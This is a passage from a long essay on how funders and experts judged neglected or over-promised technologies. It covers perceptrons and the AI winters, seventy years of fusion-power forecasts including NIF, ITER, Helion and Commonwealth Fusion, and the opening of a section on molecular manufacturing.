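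For some tasks no such weights exist, so no amount of training can find them. One example is "exclusive or" (XOR), which should give 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*. The output for (0,0) must be 0, so *t* cannot be negative. The outputs for (1,0) and (0,1) must be 1, so *a* and *b* must each exceed *t*. Their sum then exceeds 2*t*, which is at least as large as *t*, so the unit gives 1 for (1,1) when it should give 0.

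A second layer solves the problem. A hidden unit, which sits between the inputs and the output, computes AND as above and sends its signal to the output with a weight of −2. The inputs also connect directly to the output, each with a weight of 1, and the output's threshold is 0.5.

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total reaching the output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
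| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Specialists knew all this well before 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used XOR to explain the limits of single-layer networks and pointed to extra layers as the remedy.

Rosenblatt's machines also had a middle layer of units with fixed connections, each receiving input from a small part of the picture. Only the connections from that layer to the output could learn. Minsky and Papert analysed how this design would handle tasks such as parity, which means deciding whether the number of lit sensors is odd. With two sensors, this is the same as XOR. They proved that at least one middle unit would have to connect to every sensor. In Rosenblatt's Mark I perceptron, a middle unit could connect to at most 40 of the 400. They also showed that the middle units would need more and more connections as the grid grew to decide whether a figure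 is all one piece. An ordinary computer could do both tasks with a short program.

David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either, and that Rosenblatt was trying to imitate human perception. This was a fair point about the machine's purpose, but it didn't refute the theorems.

The theorems did not cover networks in which several layers could learn. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension [to such networks] is sterile". They considered confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and added that somebody might yet find a good way to train these networks.

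### From a theorem to a verdict

Many people in AI took the book as proof that the whole approach had failed. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that this became the official reading because symbolic AI was then establishing itself, with its own system for allocating money and authority. Symbolic researchers gained directly from this reading. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of symbolic AI, counted "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" as evidence in its favour when they made the case for it in 1976.

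Papert later wrote that he and Minsky were driven to write *Perceptrons* partly because they saw funds and effort going into misleading attempts to apply neural networks. In 1988 he said that the AI community had appropriated their work as proof that neural networks were "universally bad", although more than half the book concerned things perceptrons could do. In his essay *One AI or Many?* he complains that the standard history gives him a part in a fairy tale.

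The interviews in Olazaran's thesis show that most researchers had left the field before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University spent years trying to train networks with more than one adjustable layer. In about 1965 they turned to adaptive filters, which use a single trainable unit without a threshold and were later used to cancel echoes on telephone lines. The Stanford Research Institute's group ran out of money for neural networks in 1966. They hired one of Minsky's students to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and proposed a mobile robot called Shakey. They took up to two years to persuade ARPA (now DARPA) to pay for it, partly because some of the people they had to convince disliked perceptrons.

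Rosenblatt carried on, and was planning a perceptron that would see, hear and speak when he died in a boating accident in 1971. Marvin Denicoff, another ONR official, recalled that ONR could offer $40,000 or $50,000 when ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff said Rosenblatt had failed to attract that kind of money well before 1969 because he was not promising a large practical return. A Cornell colleague partly blamed his lack of funding on the Mansfield Amendment, a law of the period that required defence research to have direct military relevance.

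He had few other places to apply for funding. Technology's Stories, a history-of-technology publication, describes ARPA as the main funder of AI's first two booms. With so few funders, an approach's survival could depend on the opinion of a handful of officials.

Olazaran goes further and argues that Minsky and Papert's criticism was no more rational than the defence of neural networks, but his own interviews make that hard to accept. Widrow and two leaders of the Stanford Research Institute group told him that they had tried and failed to train several layers, and Widrow gave this as a main reason for stopping. In 1966 a funder could reasonably decline to pay for bigger machines that nobody knew how to train. It was a mistake, though, to treat the lack of a method as evidence that none would ever be found.

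### Would it have worked in 1970?

Some people reply that the verdict made little difference, because computers were far too weak. Yovits thought more money would not have helped Rosenblatt, since the hardware did not exist. A reader commenting on the essay *The Perceptron Controversy* objected that special-purpose machines would have needed unaffordable amounts of silicon.

The network that made neural networks famous in 2012 could not practically have been trained around 1970. Its training took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The fastest computer of 1969, the CDC 7600, performed about ten million a second, so it would have needed around 1,600 years. The 1.2 million labelled photographs used for training did not exist then either.

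This explains why nobody could have built a network like that in 1970, but not why an effective training method, which can be tested on a small computer, took so long to catch on. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised that method, backpropagation, in 1986. Rosenblatt's units switched abruptly between 0 and 1, so a small change to a weight deep inside a network usually had no effect and did not show which way to adjust it. Backpropagation uses units that respond smoothly. It measures the error at the output, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower that error. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

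Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the general technique behind backpropagation in 1970, and Paul Werbos described a version in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard. If more people had still been working on neural networks, somebody might have applied the technique to them years sooner. Writing off the approach therefore probably delayed the development of the methods, but delayed the results of 2012 by much less.

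### Two reports on AI's progress

Meanwhile, other funders were asking whether AI in general was delivering on its promises, of which automatic translation was one of the most expensive. In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation. In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC wrote that agencies could fund such research either as challenging science relevant to their missions or because it promised early savings or better performance. The committee decided that machine translation had been funded for the second reason and judged it on that basis.

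Machine translation did badly on that test. About 500 translators were looking for work through the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. *ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) reports that the Air Force's translation system took 109 days to deliver a document, mostly because people had to correct and produce the text afterwards. Outside contractors took at least 65 days. The committee saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation.

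Hutchins agrees that the quality was poor, but he criticizes the report. The committee considered only the US government's need for translations from Russian. It compared general-purpose systems, some of them experimental, with a 1954 demonstration built to handle a few selected sentences. The report's well-known figure of $20 million over ten years included spending on other things, and he puts the true amount nearer $12–13 million.

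The committee had judged need, cost and timing, but the public concluded that machine translation was hopeless, and US government funding largely stopped for about twenty years. ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, also recommended $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, in a statement the Academy requested because it feared the report would end support for this work too. As with the perceptron, the decline had started before the report appeared. The best-known American project, at Georgetown University, had received no funding since 1963.

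In Britain, the head of the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, then asked Sir James Lighthill for an opinion on AI. Lighthill was an expert on fluid flow, and in *Artificial Intelligence* he described his survey as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. The council published it in 1973 with replies from specialists.

Lighthill divided the field into practical automation, computer studies of the brain, and a bridge between them that consisted largely of robots. He saw some value in the first two and very little in the bridge. Much of his case rested on what he called the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search multiplies at every step. In chess, with about 35 legal moves a turn, looking four turns ahead means searching about 1.5 million positions, and looking eight ahead means more than two trillion.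 Lighthill concluded that general methods would work only on toy problems, and that larger ones would need detailed knowledge of the subject.

He was right about the programs of his day, but the explosion was less of a barrier than his argument implied. Programmers already knew how to skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. At its best, this technique cuts those two trillion positions to about three million. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by combining this kind of search with very fast hardware and a good deal of chess knowledge. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who had given AI its name, complained in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the three categories left out the field's main scientific activity, the study of problem solving in its own right.

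The council ended its support for AI at most British universities. The encyclopaedia entry *Lighthill report* notes that Lighthill expected the bridge category to be abandoned within 25 years. Twenty-five years later, robotics and general problem solving were still active subjects, though neither had produced anything like the machines their advocates had promised.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American reply

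Governments returned to AI in the 1980s with much more money. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year programme called the Fifth Generation, with a budget initially reported as about $850 million. It aimed to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge, hold conversations, translate languages and interpret pictures. The plan was to run programs written as statements of logic on many processors at once.

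By 1992 Japan had spent over $400 million, according to Andrew Pollack of *The New York Times*. The researchers had built working parallel machines, but the machines could not converse or translate as promised, and Japanese manufacturers did not want them. Ordinary computers had become cheap and fast in the meantime. The ministry offered the software free to anyone.

The Fifth Generation alarmed Americans, and in 1983 DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, planning to spend $600 million in the first five years. In their book on the programme, the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put the extra spending over ten years at about $1 billion. DARPA wanted general advances in machine intelligence, but to win support from the armed services it promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force a computerised assistant for pilots and the Navy a system for managing battles.

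This is an example of the promise-requirement cycle, because the programme then had to deliver the demonstrations. By 1987 the vehicle could follow a road in Colorado at up to about 20 km/h, but shadows could confuse its vision system, and DARPA soon ended the project. The pilot's assistant never got beyond simulators. The programme did speed up the development of parallel computers, and officials said a planning tool that grew out of DARPA's AI research produced large savings in moving supplies for the 1991 Gulf War. But Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme failed to reach its central goal of machine intelligence.

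### What people stopped calling their work

An AI winter is a sharp fall in funding and interest after such disappointments. There are usually said to have been two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. The computer scientist James Hendler, as summarised in *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025), gives three causes for the second. American funding cuts in the 1970s took five to ten years to have an effect, because projects that had already been approved ran to their end. Hardware also became much cheaper, which disrupted the existing order in research. And AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists, even though industry was using them successfully.

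A field appears to have no successes if other fields claim them. Researchers also changed the names of their work to escape unfashionable labels. For years after ALPAC, an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful", Hutchins writes. The Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics dropped "Machine Translation" from its name in 1968. When British ministers resumed funding AI in 1983, the official term was "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Other researchers said they worked on machine learning, pattern recognition or informatics.

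Neural networks had a poor reputation even among specialists in machine learning. In 2000, the organisers of the field's leading conference, Neural Information Processing Systems, pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted.

Galanos (2023) argues in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* that the idea of an "AI winter" is misleading. AI is a bundle of technologies, many of which kept developing when funding was low, and the image of seasons suggests the pattern is bound to repeat. He interviewed 25 British specialists and found they worried about hype damaging their research. Many also admitted they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funding.

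### The people who carried on

Interest in neural networks revived for a few years after backpropagation became known in 1986. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs built networks that read handwritten digits, and by the late 1990s their system was reading over 10% of the cheques in the United States. But by then most machine learning researchers preferred other methods, which were easier to analyse mathematically and often performed as well on the modest datasets available.

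How far neural networks had fallen out of favour depends on the field. In *Neurons Spike Back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) compared citations to work on symbolic methods and on neural networks, and found neural networks ahead again from the mid-1990s. Their searches covered every discipline, so the totals probably include citations from many engineers and scientists who used small networks as a practical tool. Researchers in computer vision and machine learning could still regard the approach as finished.

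The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) was unusual in supporting neural network research. It had helped to bring Hinton to the University of Toronto in 1987, and in 2004 it gave him a programme to lead, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. The sums were small and went largely on meetings and workshops. Members still had to find most of their research money elsewhere, but they gained regular contact with people who took the subject seriously.

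In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues revived confidence in neural networks by showing how to train a network with many layers by preparing one layer at a time. Such work became known as "deep learning", a name with the advantage of avoiding the word "neural". Most researchers later dropped the layer-by-layer step because they found it unnecessary with enough data and computing power.

Like the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, CIFAR backed people and let them choose their own direction. Its success with neural networks doesn't by itself show that other funders should do the same, since CIFAR supported many groups in many subjects and people tell the story of this one because it succeeded.

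### The ImageNet result

From 2010, computer vision researchers held an annual contest using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Entrants trained their programs on 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, then tested them on new pictures. A program could make five guesses for each picture and scored an error if none was right. The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011.

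In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network with eight trainable layers and 60 million adjustable numbers. Its error rate was 15.3%, and the next best team's was 26.2%. Training took about a week on two graphics cards sold for video games.

Cardon and colleagues interviewed a computer vision researcher who described the reaction to the result at a conference that October. The researcher remembered error rates of about 17% for the network and 27% for its rivals. Leading figures in the field objected that such a network could not really recognise objects, and saw about ten years of refinement discarded. When someone asked LeCun whether these models differed fundamentally from those of the 1980s, he answered that they were exactly the same. He was exaggerating, because the new network used a simpler kind of unit and a better way of preventing it from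 memorising its training examples. But the models were closely related, which supports the view that the approach had needed more data and computing power.

The contest's format helped because the organisers counted mistakes on pictures that the entrants had not trained on, so the result didn't depend on anyone's opinion of neural networks. A grant panel would have had to decide whether a marginal approach deserved a chance, with the biases that come with reading proposals. Within two years nearly all the leading entries used neural networks. Google bought the three researchers' small company in 2013, and far larger sums followed.

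### The approaches that did not come back

When advocates of unpopular ideas point out that experts also dismissed neural networks, they leave out the dismissed approaches that failed. If funders write off a hundred approaches and five later succeed, historians will write about the five, and supporters of the other ninety-five can all cite them. Nobody seems to have counted how many written-off approaches recover, but the known cases suggest that only a small minority do.

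Rosenblatt pursued two doubtful ideas in the 1960s, and only neural networks recovered. The other was memory transfer, the hypothesis that extracts from the brains of trained rats could pass on what they had learned to untrained ones. Other laboratories could not reproduce the effect reliably, and research on it had largely ended by the end of the 1970s.

An observer in 1970 could have seen some difference between neural networks and memory transfer. People knew that a network with a second layer could represent tasks that the first perceptrons could not, and that they lacked a way to train one. A relative of the perceptron was already in use in telephone engineering. Memory transfer had no dependable experiment to build on. Evidence of this kind is a better sign that a dismissed field will recover than the fact that experts were once wrong about something else. It is no guarantee, though,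 since the Fifth Generation's parallel logic machines also worked and nobody has revived them.

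## Fusion power: seventy years of forecasts

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as in the sun. The United States showed that fusion was physically possible on Earth when it set off a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Since then, people have disagreed about how to control it, what a power station would cost and when one will run. At a United Nations conference in 1955, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that somebody would find a way to control fusion within two decades.

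### What the plasma has to do

Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other and fuse only at very high speeds, so engineers have to heat the fuel to at least about 100 million °C. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons. Each reaction produces a helium nucleus and a neutron. The helium nucleus carries a fifth of the energy and can stay in the plasma and keep it hot. The neutron escapes with the rest, which a power station would collect as heat and use to make steam.

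In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out the conditions for a useful reactor. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, explain his reasoning and compare decades of experiments against it. Suppose a cubic metre of plasma contains *n* nuclei, half of each kind, at temperature *T*. The helium nuclei heat it at a rate of *n*²*RE*/4, where *R* measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature and *E* is the energy each helium nucleus carries. The plasma contains heat equal to 3*nT*. If it loses that heat over a time τ, called the energy confinement time, the rate of loss is 3*nT*/τ. The plasma keeps itself hot, or ignites, when the heating at least matches the loss:

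*n*τ ≥ 12*T* / (*RE*)

This simple form of the Lawson criterion leaves out the energy lost as radiation. At the temperatures most reactors aim for, *R* grows roughly with the square of *T*, so multiplying both sides by *T* gives a threshold that changes little with temperature. Physicists score experiments by the resulting product, *nT*τ, called the triple product. Wurzel and Hsu, who include radiation losses, put the minimum triple product for ignition at about 2.9 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³.

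A reactor can reach that score with a thin plasma that magnets hold for seconds, or with a very dense one that lasts less than a billionth of a second. But density and time can't make up for a low temperature. In one experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, the triple product passed 10²¹, which looks close to ignition, but the plasma reached only about 30 million °C, too cool to produce much fusion.

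### Three kinds of gain

"Net energy" can mean several things, depending on which energy the speaker counts.

| Measure | What it divides | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific gain | Fusion energy by the heating energy delivered to the plasma or target | 1 |
| Wall-plug gain | Fusion energy by the electricity used to run the machine | 1 |
| Engineering gain | Electricity sent to the grid by the electricity the plant uses to run itself | Above 0 |

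A plant produces net electricity only if its engineering gain is above zero. This gain is *ab*(*Q* + 1) − 1, where *Q* is the scientific gain, *a* is the share of the plant's heat that becomes electricity, and *b* is the share of the electricity used that reaches the plasma as heating. Wurzel and Hsu take 0.4 and 0.7 as typical values of *a* and *b* for a magnetic machine. With those values, the machine would power itself at a scientific gain of about 2.6, but they think a practical plant would need about 20.

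The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California uses 192 laser beams to crush a tiny capsule of fuel. On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and the fuel released 3.15, a scientific gain of 1.5. But the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, according to the reference site mythos.one, so the wall-plug gain was about 0.01. NIF has no generator, but one that turned the fusion energy into electricity at 40% efficiency would have recovered about 1.3 megajoules, less than half a per cent of what the lasers used. With lasers that inefficient, a power station would need a scientific gain of about 365 just to power them.

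The comparison is a little unfair to NIF, which the US government built with 1990s laser technology, mainly for nuclear weapons research. Wurzel and Hsu assume that a power station's lasers would be about 10% efficient, which lowers the gain needed to break even to 24 and the gain needed for a practical plant to about 100. Their 2025 update, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, lists NIF's best result as a gain of 4.13, in April 2025.

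NIF also shows the value of defining a milestone in advance. "Ignition" had several meanings, so in 1997 a National Academies committee defined it as producing more fusion energy than the laser supplied. In August 2021 a NIF shot met a different definition, based on how strongly the fuel heated itself, but fell short of the committee's. The 2022 shot met the committee's definition.

### Always thirty years away?

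Fusion research has made measurable progress, despite the old joke that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. In 1969 the Soviet T-3, a tokamak (a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold the plasma), reached a triple product of 2 × 10¹⁶. In 1995 the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton reached 7.9 × 10²⁰, nearly 40,000 times as high. On average, the triple product doubled about every 1.7 years, faster than Moore's law.

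Tokamak progress on this measure then stalled. The Princeton machine still held the tokamak record in Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 update. The Joint European Torus (JET) in England achieved the highest scientific gain in a tokamak, about 0.67, also in the 1990s. In 2023 JET released a record 69 megajoules in one shot, but at a gain of only 0.37, because its operators were testing methods for a larger machine rather than trying to raise the gain.

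The joke that fusion is always decades away is fairer as a description of the forecasts. Bhabha predicted in 1955 that controlled fusion power would arrive within two decades, but it had not arrived by 1975. In 1980 the US Congress passed a law aiming for a demonstration plant by the end of the century, but nobody built one. Fusion's defenders reply that many of these dates depended on funding.

### The 1976 plan

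Their main evidence is a plan that the US Energy Research and Development Administration published in 1976. Its planners set out five levels of spending on magnetic fusion and estimated what each would achieve. A demonstration plant could run in 1990 under the fastest programme, but would take until 2005 with a moderately growing budget. At the lowest level of spending, the country might never get a working plant.

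Annual US funding for magnetic fusion peaked at about $470 million in the mid-1980s and had fallen to about $230 million by the late 1990s, roughly a third of the peak after adjusting for inflation. The 1980 law called for funding to at least double within seven years, but Congress never provided the money. In 1986 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory finished a $372 million magnetic fusion machine, and the government shut it down before anyone had used it for an experiment.

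The planners forecast fusion by 1990 only if the government provided the funding they specified, which it did not. People who quote the date without that condition make the forecast look like a broken promise.

But the dates might have been wrong even if the money had come. The planners also had to assume that each new machine would perform well enough to justify the next, and some well-funded machines did not. The Princeton reactor's designers hoped it would break even, but its best scientific gain was about 0.3. NIF's managers planned to reach ignition by 2012, but even with the machine complete and running, it took them ten years longer. Physicists had underestimated how quickly turbulence would carry heat out of a tokamak, and how much small flaws would spoil a laser implosion. More money would probably have revealed these problems sooner, but they would still have taken time to solve.

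### ITER's schedules

ITER, an international tokamak under construction in southern France, is a better test because governments did agree to pay for it. The Soviet Union proposed the collaboration in 1985. The partners found the first full design too expensive, the United States left for several years, and the remaining partners settled on a smaller machine. In 2006 seven members, including the European Union, China and the United States, signed an agreement to build it. ITER is meant to produce ten times as much fusion power as the heating power it receives, though it will not generate electricity.

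| Schedule set in | Start of operation | Deuterium–tritium fusion | Years still to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2019 | 2027 | 17 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | 19 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | 15 |

The 2006 plan was for first plasma in 2016. Between 2010 and 2024, the date for full fusion moved back twelve years, so the wait shortened by only two years.

Funding does not explain most of this. The members divided up the manufacturing so that their own industries would gain experience, which meant that parts made on different continents had to fit together. Some sections of the vacuum vessel didn't match closely enough to weld as planned, and cooling pipes cracked. The pandemic caused further delay. These problems concern engineering and management more than plasma physics, and they suggest that a budget and an accepted design are not enough to make a date reliable.

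In 2024, the project's managers also changed the definition of "start of operation", but they made the milestone harder to reach. Earlier schedules called for a brief, low-power test in a partly finished machine, whereas the new one begins with a more complete machine that can do useful research. Outsiders therefore have to compare the old and new definitions to tell whether a changed milestone is easier or harder.

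### Helion and "net electricity"

Helion Energy, founded near Seattle in 2013, is the clearest example of a redefined target. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, became its chairman and a major backer in 2015. Helion fires two rings of plasma at each other, then squeezes the merged ring with a magnetic field. As the hot plasma expands, it pushes back on the field, and the changing field drives a current in the surrounding coils. This would let the company collect electricity without steam.

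Helion was making optimistic forecasts well before it built its current machines. SNS's *Profile on* (2025) reprints a Reddit user's list of them, including one from 2014, when chief executive David Kirtley hoped to reach net energy gain in three years "if our physics holds". The list is second-hand, but the company's more recent forecasts are easier to check. In 2021, when it raised $500 million, Helion said it expected Polaris, its seventh prototype, to demonstrate net electricity as early as 2024. It finished building Polaris at the end of 2024. In S&P Global's *Helion Energy breaks ground on fusion power plant* (2025), a spokesperson still expected the machine to generate electricity in 2025.

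Helion then changed its aim for Polaris from net electricity to "electricity from fusion", according to the Axios article *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026). Helion's *Converting fusion energy into electricity* defines this as making fusion energy and converting a portion of it into electricity in the machine's capacitors, which store energy for each pulse.

The engineering-gain formula shows how different these targets are. Helion's *How to make fusion electricity without ignition* correctly points out that a machine can produce net electricity with a scientific gain below 1 if it wastes very little of the energy it puts in. The first row below is Wurzel and Hsu's example, and the other rows use the same formula with less favourable numbers.

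| Electricity reaching the plasma | Energy recovered | Scientific gain | Returned per 100 MJ used | Net electricity? | Electricity from fusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 0.5 | 128 MJ | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | 80% | 0.5 | 96 MJ | No | Yes |
| 90% | 95% | 0.05 | 90 MJ | No | Yes |

The table favors Helion by counting neutron energy as recoverable, although a magnetic field can't capture it. Even on that assumption, a machine could meet the new target while losing electricity on every pulse.

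Helion explained on its website that "net electricity" was not well defined in the industry and had caused confusion. That is hard to accept, because the term means producing more electricity than the machine uses, and Neuhauser notes that the industry commonly uses it. The related phrase "net energy" is ambiguous, and *Talking about Q greater than 1*, by the rival company Proxima Fusion, recommends clearer wording, such as "scientific breakeven". Helion's new target could still be sensible for a prototype, since nobody has recovered fusion energy in this way before, but the company raised money on the old one.

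Dates for the power station have moved too. Helion agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft from a 50-megawatt plant, Orion, by 2028, which made a customer's contract the requirement in the promise-requirement cycle. Kirtley said that the first electricity would still reach the grid in 2028 (Blum, 2026, *Sam Altman's fusion startup Helion Energy hits 150 million degree plasma temperature*). In summer 2026 another executive, Jackie Siebens, told a conference that "in no universe" would Orion reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. On its website, Helion now promises only "initial operations" that year, without defining them. According to Siebens, the Microsoft contract requires the plant to be connected to the grid and operating by the end of 2028, but neither company has said publicly whether that includes supplying electricity.

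By November Helion was aiming for full power by the end of 2030, according to Heatmap's *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026). Kirtley was also asking Congress to extend a manufacturing tax credit, and Heatmap says the new date depends heavily on government support. If Helion misses that date, people may again argue about whether the forecast was wrong or the money never came.

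### The physicists' objections

Two papers published in 2026 raised more basic doubts. The French plasma physicist Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. He told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude", though he also described himself as on the pessimistic side about every fusion company. If he is right, Helion's situation resembles the table's third row or is worse, and even very efficient recovery wouldn't help.

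Karl Lackner, a German plasma physicist, questioned Helion's assumption that the nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. The difference matters because fusion depends on the temperature of the nuclei, while hot electrons radiate energy away. Collisions tend to even out the two temperatures, and Lackner concluded that the difference probably would not last in a power plant. It matters even more for deuterium and helium-3, the fuel Helion eventually wants to use. By Wurzel and Hsu's figures, when nuclei and electrons are equally hot, this fuel needs a triple product nearly 50 times that of deuterium and tritium to break even in the plasma.

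Helion replied on its website that its system recovers electricity much more efficiently than older estimates assume, and that it can produce fusion and recover the energy before the nuclei cool. Either claim could be true, and measurements from its Polaris machine could test both. Helion announced in February 2026 that Polaris had reached 150 million °C. That is an achievement, but it is little evidence of how long the plasma keeps its heat. *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024) names poor energy confinement as the main difficulty with this type of plasma.

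Investors have kept funding fusion. Helion had raised $1.5 billion by September 2026, and its latest funding round valued it at $15.5 billion, according to Neuhauser. *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026) reported that the company added $35 million to the round a week after Neuhauser's article. The money is not good evidence that the physics works, because an investor could reasonably stay in for a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

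### Commonwealth Fusion Systems and the value of disclosure

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of research at MIT, chose a more familiar machine, the tokamak. In 2020 its scientists and their academic colleagues published seven peer-reviewed papers on the physics of SPARC, which is intended to exceed a scientific gain of 1. They predicted a gain of about 11, and more than 2 under pessimistic assumptions. SPARC can be much smaller than ITER because its magnets use a newer superconductor that allows stronger fields, and fusion power rises steeply with field strength.

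Publishing the design helped show where the uncertainty lay. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), the company's chief science officer recalls that reviewers accepted the plasma physics but doubted that anyone could build the magnets. The company therefore built a full-scale test magnet first. It worked in 2021, and investors then put in $1.8 billion. This is close to how milestones should work, although the account comes from the company's own blog.

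Commonwealth has missed dates too. In 2021 it expected SPARC to show net fusion energy by 2025. At the end of August 2026 it was still building the machine. It planned to begin operating it "in coming months" and to run lower-power tests before any attempt at a gain above 1. Its first power station, a 400-megawatt plant called ARC, should follow in the early 2030s. The company published five peer-reviewed papers on ARC in 2026, according to Slashdot's *Commonwealth Fusion Makes the Physics Case For Its 400 MW Reactor*.

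Helion's *FAQ & technical resources* lists journal papers and many conference talks, the kind of material outside physicists need to criticise its work. Outsiders can check Helion's theory this way, but that doesn't tell them how well its machine performs. Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 update added peer-reviewed results from four other private companies but none from Helion.

Other companies have published more detail, which lets outsiders check their claims. *Overview of the Helios Design* (2025), about a plant planned by Thea Energy, shows how 958 megawatts of fusion power would become about 390 megawatts of net electricity, so an engineer can challenge any step. When Lackner and colleagues criticised the German company Marvel Fusion, it answered in *Reply to "Comments to Marvel Fusions Mixed Fuels Reactor Concept"* (2025) that they had applied a formula for how particles slow down in plasma at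 temperatures beyond its valid range. The reply gave other physicists a specific calculation to check, though it did not settle the matter.

Disclosure therefore seems to help outsiders judge whether a design could work much more than it helps them judge when it will be ready. ITER's designs are about as open as any in the field, but its schedules were still wrong. Companies with conventional physics may also publish more because they have less to fear from reviewers, so openness could partly be a sign of a stronger case rather than a cause of better judgement. Where a company has real trade secrets, an outside body could examine the data in confidence, as DARPA does for quantum computing companies.

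### What private money has changed

Private fusion companies raised $4.5 billion in a year and now number more than 50, according to a *Financial Times* item reposted in nuclear-news' *Could nuclear fusion become economically viable?* (2026). These companies have widened the range of designs. Wurzel and Hsu noted in 2021 that most of them had chosen approaches that had produced weaker results than tokamaks or lasers, expecting them to be cheaper or easier to sell. Public money helped start some of this work. *Retrospective of the ARPA-E ALPHA fusion program* (2019) describes a US programme for low-cost concepts that supported Helion and others.

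That programme also made results more accessible. Helion reported its plasma density, magnetic field and confinement time to an independent panel in 2018, and the retrospective published them. Private investors can ask for the same information and keep it to themselves. Wurzel and Hsu warn that advocates sometimes overstate their triple products, especially in unpublished material, by using pulse length instead of energy confinement time.

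Wurzel and Hsu, who assess progress in fusion, both worked for ARPA-E in 2021, but by 2025 Hsu had moved to Lowercarbon Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in fusion. Their figures come from published experiments, so readers can check them, but there are now fewer experts with no financial interest in the outcome.

Investors also want to know about costs. In 2026 researchers proposed an "economic Q", which adds factors such as construction cost and energy price to the physics (Banks, 2026, *Researchers propose 'economic Q' metric for judging fusion power plant viability*). *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants* (2026), an analysis of this kind, was written entirely by people who work for a firm that advises fusion investors.

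In a 2026 *Nature Energy* paper, Tang and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave a less encouraging estimate of fusion's experience rate, the percentage by which a technology's cost falls each time the total amount built doubles. Earlier projections had assumed 8–20%. The researchers looked at how unit size, complexity and the need for customisation had affected other technologies, and concluded that 2–8% was more realistic. After ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase in the total built, a 20% rate would cut costs by 89%, an 8% rate by 57%, and a 2% rate by 18%.

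No commercial fusion plant exists, so these rates are inferred from other industries. They are still better supported than a hopeful assumption, and they matter because the first plants will probably be expensive. In a summary of the study in *Nuclear energy*, Tang, Noll and colleagues advise governments not to rely on fusion, or fund it, as a core part of future clean energy unless different designs emerge. That advice goes further than their numbers support, since a country might want a reliable source of power even at a higher price.

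The estimate covers magnetic and laser fusion, the two leading approaches. Smaller machines that a factory could mass-produce might become cheaper faster, and Helion says it wants to build them. For now, investors who prefer such machines for their costs have to accept weaker evidence that the physics will work.

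## Molecular manufacturing: an argument over possibility, tested in 2026

Molecular manufacturing would use machines to hold reactive molecules and bring them together at chosen places, building a product with every atom where the designer wanted it. It never had a proof of possibility like the one the hydrogen bomb gave fusion, and its advocates and critics argued for decades about whether chemistry would allow it at all. In 2026 a Canadian company reported experiments that bear directly on part of that argument.

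### Drexler's proposal

The American engineer Eric Drexler set out the idea in a 1981 paper. Living cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosome, which builds proteins by joining amino acids in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. Drexler argued that if chemists learned to design proteins, they could make their own molecular machines and use those to make better ones from tougher materials.

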